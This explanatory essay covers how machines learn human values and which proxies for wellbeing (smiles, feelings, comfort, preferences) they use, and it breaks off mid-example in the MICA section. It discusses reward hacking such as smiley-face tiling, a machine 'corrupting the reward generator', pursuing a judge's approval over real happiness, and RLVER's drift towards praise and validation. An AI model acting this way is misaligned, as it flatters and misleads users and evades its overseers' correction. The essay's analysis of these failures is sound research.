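# Comfort, satisfaction and happiness: proxies for wellbeing in machines that learn human values

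## Learning human values from what people do and say

Value learning is the attempt to build a machine that infers what people value from evidence such as their behaviour, ratings or choices between options, and acts on what it infers instead of on a goal written by hand. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, took up the idea because the usual way of giving a learning machine its goal fails for most of the things people care about.

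The usual way to specify a system's goal is with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or answers. Training pushes the system to make that number as high as possible. For a board game the rule is short, one point for a win and none for a loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes tasks for which nobody knows how to write the rule, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple version that roughly captures "a clean table" will often reward behaviour that no one would call cleaning.

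"Make people's lives go well" is much harder to write as code than "clean the table". No sensor detects whether a life is going well, and people who have thought hard about what that means disagree. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to law, where even very long statutes need people to interpret their spirit. They add that systems by default end up optimising clicks and watch time, because these are easy to measure and happiness, good judgment and meaningful experience are not.

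When a machine learns its goal from people, someone must still make moral decisions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that these include whose behaviour the machine learns from and whether to leave out people whose conduct is plainly unethical. People can also be mistaken about what is good, so no amount of data about their behaviour can settle what a machine ought to do.

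### Two ways to infer a goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose a woman walks to work through a park every morning, although the main road would save her ten minutes. If she chooses well, walking through the park is worth at least ten minutes of her time, and any reward function that assigns it a lower value must be wrong. More observations like this rule out more reward functions.

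Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell had to add a rule of thumb for choosing the one under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that learns to perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The algorithm is therefore useful for getting a task done, but not for finding out what the expert cares about.

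Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward function from people's judgements of behaviour, so nobody has to demonstrate the task. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach skills that a person can recognise but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Their system ran three processes at the same time. A simulated robot tried things out. Contractors, who had read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips a second or two long and marked the better one. A neural network adjusted its reward function to fit the contractors' choices, and the robot was trained towards behaviour that the current function scored highly. With about an hour of human time, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

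Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a broad range of written instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They began with GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers for it to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which yields six to 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. They then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. Contractors preferred the answers of a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those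 of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so comparisons carry a lot of information about what people like in an answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several methods that developers now apply once a model has learned to predict text. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, bases the reward on an automatic check, for instance of the answer to a mathematics problem. Nobody has an automatic check for whether advice left someone better off, so for questions like that the training signal still comes from human judgement or another model's imitation of it.

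### How comparisons become numbers

The standard reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives to answer A. Then:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks A, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's score rises further above the other. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

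The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate scores from choices. The gap r(A) − r(B) is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. If raters pick A 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the learned gap is the logarithm of 2.7, about 1.0. A share of 88% gives a gap of about 2.0, and 99% gives about 4.6. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Like an Elo difference, the learned gap estimates how likely an outcome is, in this case that a rater picks A, and doesn't measure whether A is good for anyone.

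The learned gap also describes what raters pick, and it is not measured in units of wellbeing. The scores have no fixed zero either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as scores of 101 and 100. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A zero from their reward model therefore means "about as good as what a contractor would have written", not "no benefit to the reader".

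The size of a gap also doesn't measure what is at stake. The gap is 1.0 if 73% of raters prefer one wording of a birthday greeting to another, and it is still 1.0 if 73% prefer the advice to see a doctor over the advice to wait, though someone's life may depend on that advice.

An economist might argue that the gap between two scores does measure strength of preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit, a standard model in which each option has a hidden utility and people choose between options with some noise. The gap is then the difference in utility, measured in units of that noise. This reading requires the hidden utilities to exist, and Pukdee and colleagues show that not every set of comparisons fits that assumption. Suppose raters pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The gaps add up, so the formula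 predicts that they will pick A over C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and training finds the closest fit.

The utilities would also have to be someone's. According to the survey, when raters differ, pooling their comparisons produces a single score that depends partly on which raters the developer sampled and how the training combines their answers, so the score is not a neutral "human preference".

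The way developers collect comparisons also makes them a less accurate record of what people value. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it is false.

### Target and proxy

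The target is what someone cares about, and a proxy is the measurable quantity that they use in its place. Here the target is wellbeing: how well a person's life goes for that person. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, explain that on most definitions nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so researchers look for quantities that they expect to rise and fall with it. A proxy that relates closely to the unobservable thing has high "construct validity", and there is often a trade-off between construct validity and ease of measurement. Financial welfare is fairly easy to measure, but it often fails to translate into life satisfaction. Health looks like a safer bet, above all near the end of life, when so much else depends on it. Yet one study that Gabriel and colleagues cite found that illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in the wellbeing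 that people at that stage reported. (Reported wellbeing is a proxy too, which makes the result harder to read than it looks.)

RLHF relies on a chain of proxies for what is good for the user. The user wants something that may or may not be good for them, and types a prompt to get it. A contractor who has never met the user guesses from the prompt what they wanted and picks an answer, and the reward model predicts that pick. Each step can lose information about what is good for the user.

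Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a particular set of labelers, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Two labelers agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time (a different quantity from the 73% in the worked case above). The researchers' own preferences also influenced the model through the labeling instructions, and those of OpenAI's customers through the prompts. The researchers add that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily what those people want.

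### What a system might be aligned with

A designer has to choose a target before asking how well a proxy tracks it. Gabriel distinguishes six candidates, and an example helps to tell them apart. At one in the morning, a man with an early shift tells the assistant in his television to play the next episode.

| Target | What the system does | At one in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally tells it to do | Plays the next item in the queue, even if it is a trailer |
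| Expressed intentions | What the person means | Plays the next episode of his series |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Lines up three episodes, because he usually watches three |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Stops after one, if that is what he would want with tomorrow clearly in view |
| Interest or wellbeing | What is objectively best for the person | Gives weight to his sleep, whatever he would ask for |
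| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Also keeps the volume down for the neighbours |

Gabriel finds a problem at each stage. Literal obedience can produce results that people don't want, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Behaviour includes choices that people make out of addiction or ignorance. To learn informed preferences, a machine must apply a corrective filter to what it observes, and a rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

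Interest fares better in Gabriel's view, because most people accept some core elements of a good life, such as health, security and relationships. It is still incomplete: stealing may be in a person's interest without being something they are entitled to do. Gabriel ends up in favour of principles, chosen by a fair process, that can combine the other targets. (The word "value" needs care here. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert notes, it means a numerical estimate of future reward, and papers on RLHF do not always separate that sense from the moral one.)

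The two methods have more modest targets on this list than people sometimes suppose. Inverse reinforcement learning, applied to everyday behaviour, yields revealed preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned their model to the user's inferred intention. Anyone who claims that such a system serves its users' wellbeing therefore needs a further argument connecting what people chose or meant to how their lives go.

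### Three theories of wellbeing

That argument needs an account of what wellbeing is. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define it as what is non-instrumentally good for someone, meaning good in itself rather than as a means to something else. Money, by contrast, is good for a person because of what it brings. Philosophers disagree about what is good in itself for a person, and usually sort the answers into three theories.

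Hedonism equates wellbeing with the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill are its best-known defenders. On this view, a friendship, a university degree or a lottery win is good for a person only to the extent that it adds to their pleasure or reduces their pain. Critics doubt that pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when their desires are fulfilled, whether or not they feel satisfied. Some versions count only desires about the overall shape of a life, not passing wishes. Versions also differ on whether the desires that matter are the ones people reveal in their behaviour or the ones they would have after clear, informed thought. This matches the distinction between revealed and informed preferences in Gabriel's list. On any version, something adds to a person's wellbeing only if they want it.

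Objective-list theories drop that condition. In these theories, certain things, typically including pleasure, knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people regardless of how they feel about them. Defenders must specify what belongs on the list, who decides, and when the list may override what a person wants.

The theories disagree about ordinary cases, such as a woman who believes all her life that her husband is faithful and dies happy without learning that he was not. A hedonist would say she lost nothing through the affair, provided it never affected her experience. A desire theorist would say she lost something, because she wanted a faithful husband and not just the belief that she had one. An objective-list theorist who counts honest relationships among the goods would also see a loss, even if the woman had never cared about fidelity. Her smiles, her survey answers and her decision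 to stay could have been the same whether or not he was faithful.

How strongly a signal indicates wellbeing therefore depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would treat a smile as fairly direct evidence of wellbeing, while a desire theorist would treat it as at most a hint that something the person wanted has happened. The proxies discussed below are, in order, outward signs of feeling, feelings themselves, the judgements people make about them, and preferences.

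## Happiness read from faces, voices and words

A smile is the most familiar outward sign that someone feels good, so a machine that learns what people value might start with smiles. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, suggested this in 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought this approach would end in disaster, and alignment researchers still argue about what each man got right.

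### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years. He did not think rules could keep such machines safe, because rules are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would look for loopholes, as a lawyer does. Learning needs something that reinforces some behaviours and discourages others, as food and pain do in animals, and Hibbard wanted human happiness to play this role for the machines.

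Under his plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire" (permanently fix) the result as the values of a more capable machine. People's happiness would serve as positive reinforcement for that machine, and their unhappiness as negative reinforcement. The machine would read people's reactions as they went about their lives, so nobody would have to demonstrate a task, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or compare two clips, as in RLHF.

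Besides responding to people's present smiles, Hibbard's machine would learn to predict their future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as rewards. He warned against reducing these to average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted the machine to act like a mother who values each of her children and attends most to the one who needs it.

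### Many concepts fit the same examples

In a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He explains the reasoning behind the question in *Magical Categories* (2008).

He begins from the fact that labelled examples never pick out a single concept. For example, there are 16 possible black-and-white images two pixels wide and two pixels high, and 65,536 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". If a teacher labels ten of the images, 64 of those ways still agree with every label. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, so no teacher could label more than a tiny fraction of them.

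Something other than the labels must therefore determine how the machine treats a new image. This is its inductive bias, the built-in tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks.

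Photographs of happy people leave the same kind of room. At least three concepts fit them:

| Case | Human happiness | A smile on a human face | Any smile-shaped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling woman in a training photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowning man in a training photograph | No | No | No |
| Cat, boat or car in a training photograph | No | No | No |
| Face that a machine has fixed in a permanent smile | No | Yes | Yes |
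| Molecule-sized smiley face | No | No | Yes |

The concepts classify everything in the training set the same way and differ only on things that do not exist yet. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well whichever concept it has learned. It cannot produce the cases in the last two rows, so it is never corrected on them. Once it can produce them, the concepts lead to different actions, and molecule-sized smiley faces are far easier to make than happy people. Yudkowsky thinks the number of smiley faces would then far outweigh people's frowns.

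He adds that a perfect concept of a human smile would not help, because the machine could still fix people's faces in place.

The argument shows that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about which concept a machine has learned, but not that the machine will learn a bad one. Which concept it learns depends on the inductive bias of real learning systems, which nobody can work out by counting concepts. Engineers could put drawings of smiley faces among the "no" examples, but that would only deal with the last row of the table, not with cases nobody has thought of.

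### What Hibbard conceded and what he kept

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He argued that anyone able to build a super-intelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would not mistake a tiny drawing for a face. In a public statement, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's scenario a contradiction because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

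Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell the two apart. A single differing pixel is enough to distinguish two pictures, but deciding which of them counts as a "yes" requires information that neither picture contains. In Yudkowsky (2006), also headed *Re: Two draft papers*, he pointed out that somebody who wanted a detector of cloudy weather might have given the army's network exactly the same photographs and been dismayed when it learned to find tanks. No increase in the network's size would have solved this problem. Similarly, a postal clerk and a collector can both tell a used stamp from an unused one, but the clerk rejects the used stamp that the collector would pay for.

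Yudkowsky is right about this, and the charge of contradiction is wrong, because a machine can detect every difference between a drawing and a face and still have a reward function that gives them the same score.

Hibbard's better reply was that he had changed the design. In a 2004 paper he replaced the fixed recogniser with two processes that learn side by side. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises reinforce it by agreeing with its judgements. The other learns how to act, and its reward is the happiness that the first process identifies. In his second email of June 2006, Hibbard said he now repudiated hard-wiring, though he was not sure it would inevitably go wrong. His target was still the long-term happiness of everyone collectively.

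He also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the idea, in which the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any person and keeps relearning as people change. It models what makes each individual happy in the long term and how people affect one another's happiness. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness and combines people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to change the size of the population. It scores the dead as maximally unhappy, so it gains nothing by killing unhappy people.

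Most of these conditions deal with how to add up happiness, which Yudkowsky had not criticised. Continued learning is relevant to his argument because it lets people correct the machine when new cases turn up. Yudkowsky replied that agreement is another signal that is easy to imitate. A machine that learns from people saying yes might build molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In an earlier email in the exchange, Yudkowsky (2006) had said that corrections would come too late once the machine was powerful enough to produce such things. The value of continued learning therefore depends on whether people can still correct the machine when the strange cases arrive, and neither man had evidence about that.

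Hibbard later moved closer to his critic, Yudkowsky. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) places him at the forefront of warnings about machines that follow simple instructions to harmful ends. Hibbard still wants machines to learn human values statistically, since he thinks people cannot write them down as rules. But he now describes a danger he calls "corrupting the reward generator", in which a machine raises its score by changing the people whose responses determine it. His remedy is to judge an outcome from the perspective of people at a different time, for instance before the machine acted. Fixing faces in a smile would then not raise the machine's score, because people whose faces had not yet been altered would not approve. Hibbard also hopes that humanity will use such machines to find meaning in scientific discovery and not end up in a "hedonistic dead end". This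 differs considerably from his 2001 proposal.

### How much a face shows

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on how often people's faces show anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise when they feel them. They looked for reliability, meaning that people in a given emotional state usually make the expected face, and for specificity, meaning that they seldom make it in other states. Inferring a feeling from a face requires both.

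In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to stir an emotion, ask them what they feel, and record their faces. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, so either one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

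Specificity is harder to judge, because most studies do not report how often the face appears without the emotion. That figure matters as much as how often the face appears with it. Suppose a man is happy half the time, and smiles in 40% of his happy moments and 20% of his unhappy ones. Seeing him smile raises the probability that he is happy from 50% to 67%. If he takes a job that requires him to smile at customers, and starts smiling in 40% of his unhappy moments too, seeing him smile leaves the probability at 50%.

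Smiles that reach the eyes are not much more reliable as signs of happiness than other smiles. People can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes, when they are not happy, though many have thought that it shows real happiness. Barrett and colleagues cite two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. In the first, eight of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, all while interacting with someone. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did, so a machine that learned to elicit Duchenne smiles might partly learn to provide people with an audience.

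The reviewers conclude that these facial configurations are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state from them. They think faces carry meaning, but that the meaning varies with the person, the culture and the situation.

Happiness may be somewhat easier to read from faces than the averages suggest. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Happiness was one of only three emotions, out of 13, that the actors portrayed with moderate reliability and specificity. But actors pose to be understood, and Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces match the stereotypes more closely than spontaneous ones do. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) reports stronger evidence that faces convey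 emotion. It uses 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. A system that tracks many subtle facial movements may therefore learn more about a person's emotions than one that only detects smiles.

The labels are also a problem. According to Barrett and colleagues, no measurement of heart rate, sweating or brain activity yet identifies an emotion consistently across studies. Researchers have to rely on what people report about themselves or what observers judge them to feel. Hibbard wanted a recogniser more accurate than any human being, but human judgement is the only standard for checking it. At best, it could match what someone reports about their own feelings better than other people could.

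### Predicting feelings from the situation

A machine can try to predict how someone will feel from what is happening to them, without looking at their face. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested this with short video clips in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*. They were concerned about recommendation systems that optimize for watch time, because content that provokes envy or anger can hold people's attention while making them unhappy.

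The researchers collected 61,046 clips, on average about 14 seconds long, and removed the sound so that music would not reveal the mood. About 13 paid annotators watched each clip and reported which of 27 emotions it evoked most strongly. The best model's top guess was among the viewers' three strongest emotions for 68.9% of clips. Random guessing would score 11.1%, and always guessing amusement, the most common emotion, scored 35.7%.

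For a second dataset, annotators compared pairs of clips and chose the more pleasant one. The researchers trained models on these choices using the formula that RLHF uses to turn comparisons into scores. The best model picked the more pleasant clip 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It ordered lists of three or four clips perfectly 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

Mazeika and colleagues present pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing, and cite hedonist philosophers in support. Even a hedonist should be careful with the result, because a person's reaction to 14 seconds of silent video is a tiny part of the pleasure and pain in their life. The accuracy also comes from easy cases, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least eight of nine annotators agreed.

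The researchers also found that the amount of joy viewers reported predicted which clip they would find more pleasant only 51% of the time, close to chance. All 27 emotions together predicted it 89.6% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the researchers deliberately included pairs of clips that evoked similar emotions, but a machine that counted only joy would still have missed nearly all the differences between these clips.

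Language models have since become good at written tests of emotional understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with a reported human average of 56%. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reported that systems that also take in images and sound were still behind people on core emotional scenarios.

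Models score lower on harder questions. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, wrote 480 test items in English and Chinese and tested nine models from 2025 on them. Some items asked about emotions a character shows openly, and others about emotions the character hides. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 60% of the open emotions and 32% of the hidden ones. The best score on hidden emotions in English was 38%, though newer models may do better. In one workplace scene, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models identified the colleague's emotion as hurt, but the test's answer key lists dissatisfaction. The key records expert judgement, so some "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

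Lv and colleagues also compared the models in open conversation, and found that being good at recognising emotions did not make a model good at responding to them. GPT-5 had the second-highest average on the recognition and reasoning items in both languages, yet it came last of the nine in Chinese conversation and second to last in English. Kimi-k2, a Chinese model with a much lower test score, came first in English. In one case, a woman describes making a candlelit anniversary dinner for a husband who came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of solutions. A rival model, Doubao, described the hurt she had not expressed. Lv and colleagues judged Doubao more attuned, but their comparison does not show which answer would have helped her or her marriage more.

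### Knowing what happiness is and pursuing it

Better recognition weakens one part of Yudkowsky's case. In *Magical Categories* he described the real difficulty as communicating the boundaries of a category such as "good", which no set of training examples fully marks out. He mocked the idea that a neural network could learn such a category from a few good and bad examples, and compared it to making a chess program by showing a network won and lost games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess in roughly that way. It trained a network on the results of games against itself and combined the network with a search through possible moves.

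Some alignment researchers conclude that the pessimism of 2008 was overdone. Image generators trained on photographs produce human faces with nothing important missing, although nobody could write down what makes a face look right. These researchers expect learned concepts of happiness, and perhaps of goodness, to include everything important too. Current language models can explain why a molecule-sized smiley face is not a happy person, and they learned this from ordinary text, without labelled examples.

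Others accept that a very intelligent machine would understand happiness but doubt that it would pursue it. A good salesman on commission can notice a customer's unease and may use it to close the sale. A language model's knowledge of happiness comes mostly from the text it learned to predict, while its reward function comes from raters or an automatic score. If raters favour answers that sound caring, the model learns to write them, and understanding emotion well makes it better at this whether or not the user benefits.

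An obvious response is to put the knowledge into the reward by having one language model judge how people would feel and training another on its judgments. Researchers have already trained language models on scores for a simulated user's emotions. Such a judge has a much richer concept of happiness than Hibbard's smile detector could have had, but the model in training is still rewarded for the judgment rather than for the happiness. A judge that is right about ordinary cases can be wrong about the unusual ones that a search for high scores finds, just as the image a face detector scores highest may not look like a face.

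Yudkowsky imagined a machine that acquires its values while it is too simple to grasp what its makers mean, and understands them only when it is too powerful to correct. Language models could instead discuss happiness in detail while their developers could still retrain them, which gives developers an opportunity he did not expect. Sceptics answer that a model's understanding may not be good enough in the cases that matter until it is too capable for anyone to reshape its goals. Scores of around a third on hidden emotions give that answer some support, though only for the models of 2025.

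On balance, the claim that examples cannot convey the concept of happiness looks much weaker than it did in 2008, but the claim that a machine can have the concept and pursue something else is as strong as it was then. A model that pursues happiness and one that pursues a judge's approval can behave identically as long as the judge is right.

Even a machine that pursued happiness, in the sense of how people feel, could fail them on some theories of wellbeing. If it knew exactly how the deceived wife felt about her marriage and acted to keep her feeling that way, it would have a reason to help her husband hide the affair.

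## Comfort as the absence of unmet needs

A machine that can estimate how people feel still needs a rule for which feelings to aim for. One simple rule is to remove bad feelings. Comfort, in this sense, is the absence of discomfort or unmet need. Engineers often model it as closeness to a set point, the state a system returns to after a disturbance. A thermostat set to 20°C works this way, and so does much of the human body. The body corrects its temperature and water balance when they stray, and produces feelings such as cold and thirst that prompt the person to help.

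The model requires only a list of needs and a way to measure how far a person is from the set point on each. The designer combines these distances into one number and rewards the machine when that number falls. The number cannot go below zero, so the model cannot represent any wellbeing beyond having every need met.

### Why simple models of emotion lead to comfort

Suppose a robot looks after a 78-year-old man who has just had a hip replaced. It knows nothing about emotion except whether he seems more or less upset than a moment ago. Over a day he gets cold, thirsty, stiff and worried about a letter from the bank, and he sighs or complains each time. When he is cold, the robot brings a blanket, and he stops shivering within minutes. It gets dozens of lessons like this every day, and it can work out what helped because each result follows so soon after the action.

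The man also wants to walk his daughter down the aisle in June. The robot will find out only once whether it helped him do that, months later and after thousands of actions that may have contributed. In the meantime, he has exercises to do that make him wince. The robot will quickly learn about blankets but will learn hardly anything about how to help him walk at the wedding, and it will find that he is less upset on days when he skips the exercises.

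Researchers call a reward dense if it arrives after nearly every action and sparse if it arrives rarely. Discomfort gives a dense signal because it is frequent, usually has a nearby cause, and changes fast. People also tend to mention it, but seldom remark that nothing is wrong. A designer looking for a signal that works well for training can therefore end up targeting comfort without deciding that comfort is what matters.

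Two recent systems for emotional support in conversation, RLVER and MICA, reward language models in roughly this way. Neither team claims to measure happiness. The systems are useful here because their rewards are exactly defined.

### RLVER: a simulated user's mood as the reward

Reinforcement learning takes thousands of practice conversations, so researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent built a simulated user for them. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that plays someone with a problem. Its instructions give it a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from a chatbot, it reasons about how such a person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, writes down private thoughts, and answers. The researchers wanted to know whether users would feel "relaxed and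 happy" after the conversation, and they grade the chatbot by the final emotion score.

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turned this test into a training environment. The reward for a conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100. The prompt describes the user as a friend and gives the chatbot the goal of improving the friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 invented situations. On the Sentient Benchmark, which has 100 further situations, the average final score rose from 13.3 before training to 79.2 for their best version, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

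The researchers call the reward "verifiable", but the word means less here than it does for mathematics problems. A consistent procedure produces the emotion score, but there is no person whose mood it could be checked against. There is also little evidence that the score tracks human feelings. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the score and ratings on an established questionnaire about helping relationships, but a language model, DeepSeek-V3, filled in the questionnaire. It based its answers on the private thoughts of the simulated user, which was also DeepSeek-V3 by default, so the correlation shows that the simulator's scores agree with the thoughts it generated.

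A later comparison suggests that the chatbot had partly adapted to its simulator. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER on the Sentient Benchmark with three other models as judges. RLVER scored 46.5, 53.1 and 65.0, while the untrained model scored 9.1, 7.6 and 31.9, so most of the improvement remained with two of the judges and about half with the third. On EMPA, a different test of emotional support, RLVER scored no higher than the untrained model with two of the three judges.

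What the chatbot learned to do is more revealing than its scores. Wang and colleagues gave each simulated user one of eight hidden wishes:

| What the simulated user wants | Training situations |
|---|---|
| To hear that they were not at fault | 66 |
| Deep empathy with their feelings | 64 |
| Attentive listening | 63 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |
| Guidance in reflecting on the incident | 66 |
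| Critical analysis of the underlying problem | 66 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that gets them out of their difficulty | 58 |

The wishes for agreement, empathy, listening and praise make up exactly half of the 500 situations. In the other half, the user wants help with thinking or acting. Yet during training the chatbot came to use praise and deep empathy much more often, while advice and analysis stayed rare. (The advice did get better. Early in training it lowered the emotion score by about four points on average, and by the end, in the best version, it raised the score.)

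Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. Another explanation is that their simulated users were easy to cheer up. The researchers note that the standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement unrelated to what the user wanted. They also built a stricter version, whose mood improved only when the chatbot addressed the user's wish. The chatbot trained with the stricter version scored lower, at 66.4 instead of 79.2. It scored lower even when tested with strict users, at 44.7 against 59.6. The researchers suspect the strict simulator gave too little positive feedback for a weak model to learn from. If so, a designer who picks whichever simulator gives the best results will tend to pick one that general encouragement can satisfy.

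The problem is clearest when someone wants to hear that they were not at fault. If a man has shouted at his son and wants to hear that the boy deserved it, agreeing with him raises his emotion score whether or not the boy did. The son is not simulated, so his mood isn't counted.

### MICA: unmet needs as a distance

MICA, from researchers at NatureSelect, a company that develops AI companions, explicitly uses the set-point model. It builds on the company's EMPA test, which is based on the idea that distress is a departure from equilibrium (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). *EMPA* describes a simulated user by three numbers, one for each kind of need. Cognitive need is the need for someone to understand the situation and help make sense of it. Affective need is the need to have one's feelings recognised and accepted. "Proactive" need concerns feeling able to act. A language model acting as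 judge estimates the three needs at the start, then scores how far the chatbot's replies reduce or increase each one. All three numbers are zero at the origin, which represents equilibrium.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, turn this into a reward. Write x, y and z for the remaining cognitive, affective and proactive needs. The user's distance from the origin is:

φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

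The chatbot's reward for a reply is the user's distance from having no unmet needs before the reply, minus that distance afterward.

Take a woman who has fallen out with her closest friend. She is hurt, and she cannot make sense of the quarrel. The judge puts her at (3, 4, 0), a distance of 5. The chatbot could reassure her that she has understood the situation correctly and has nothing left to work out. If this brings her cognitive need to zero, she is at (0, 4, 0), a distance of 4, and the reply earns +1. Alternatively, the chatbot could ask whether something she said earlier might have started the quarrel. The question hurts and does not help her understand anything yet, so she moves to (3, 5, 0). That is a distance of about 5.83, and the reply earns about −0.83. (In MICA itself, unmet needs are negative numbers that rise towards zero, because the judge gives positive marks for progress.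 The distances are the same.)

The hard question may still pay off later. When the rewards for a whole conversation are added up, every distance in the middle cancels:

(φ₀ − φ₁) + (φ₁ − φ₂) + … + (φ₍T−1₎ − φ_T) = φ₀ − φ_T

The total is simply the starting distance minus the final distance. Here are two conversations of three replies each:

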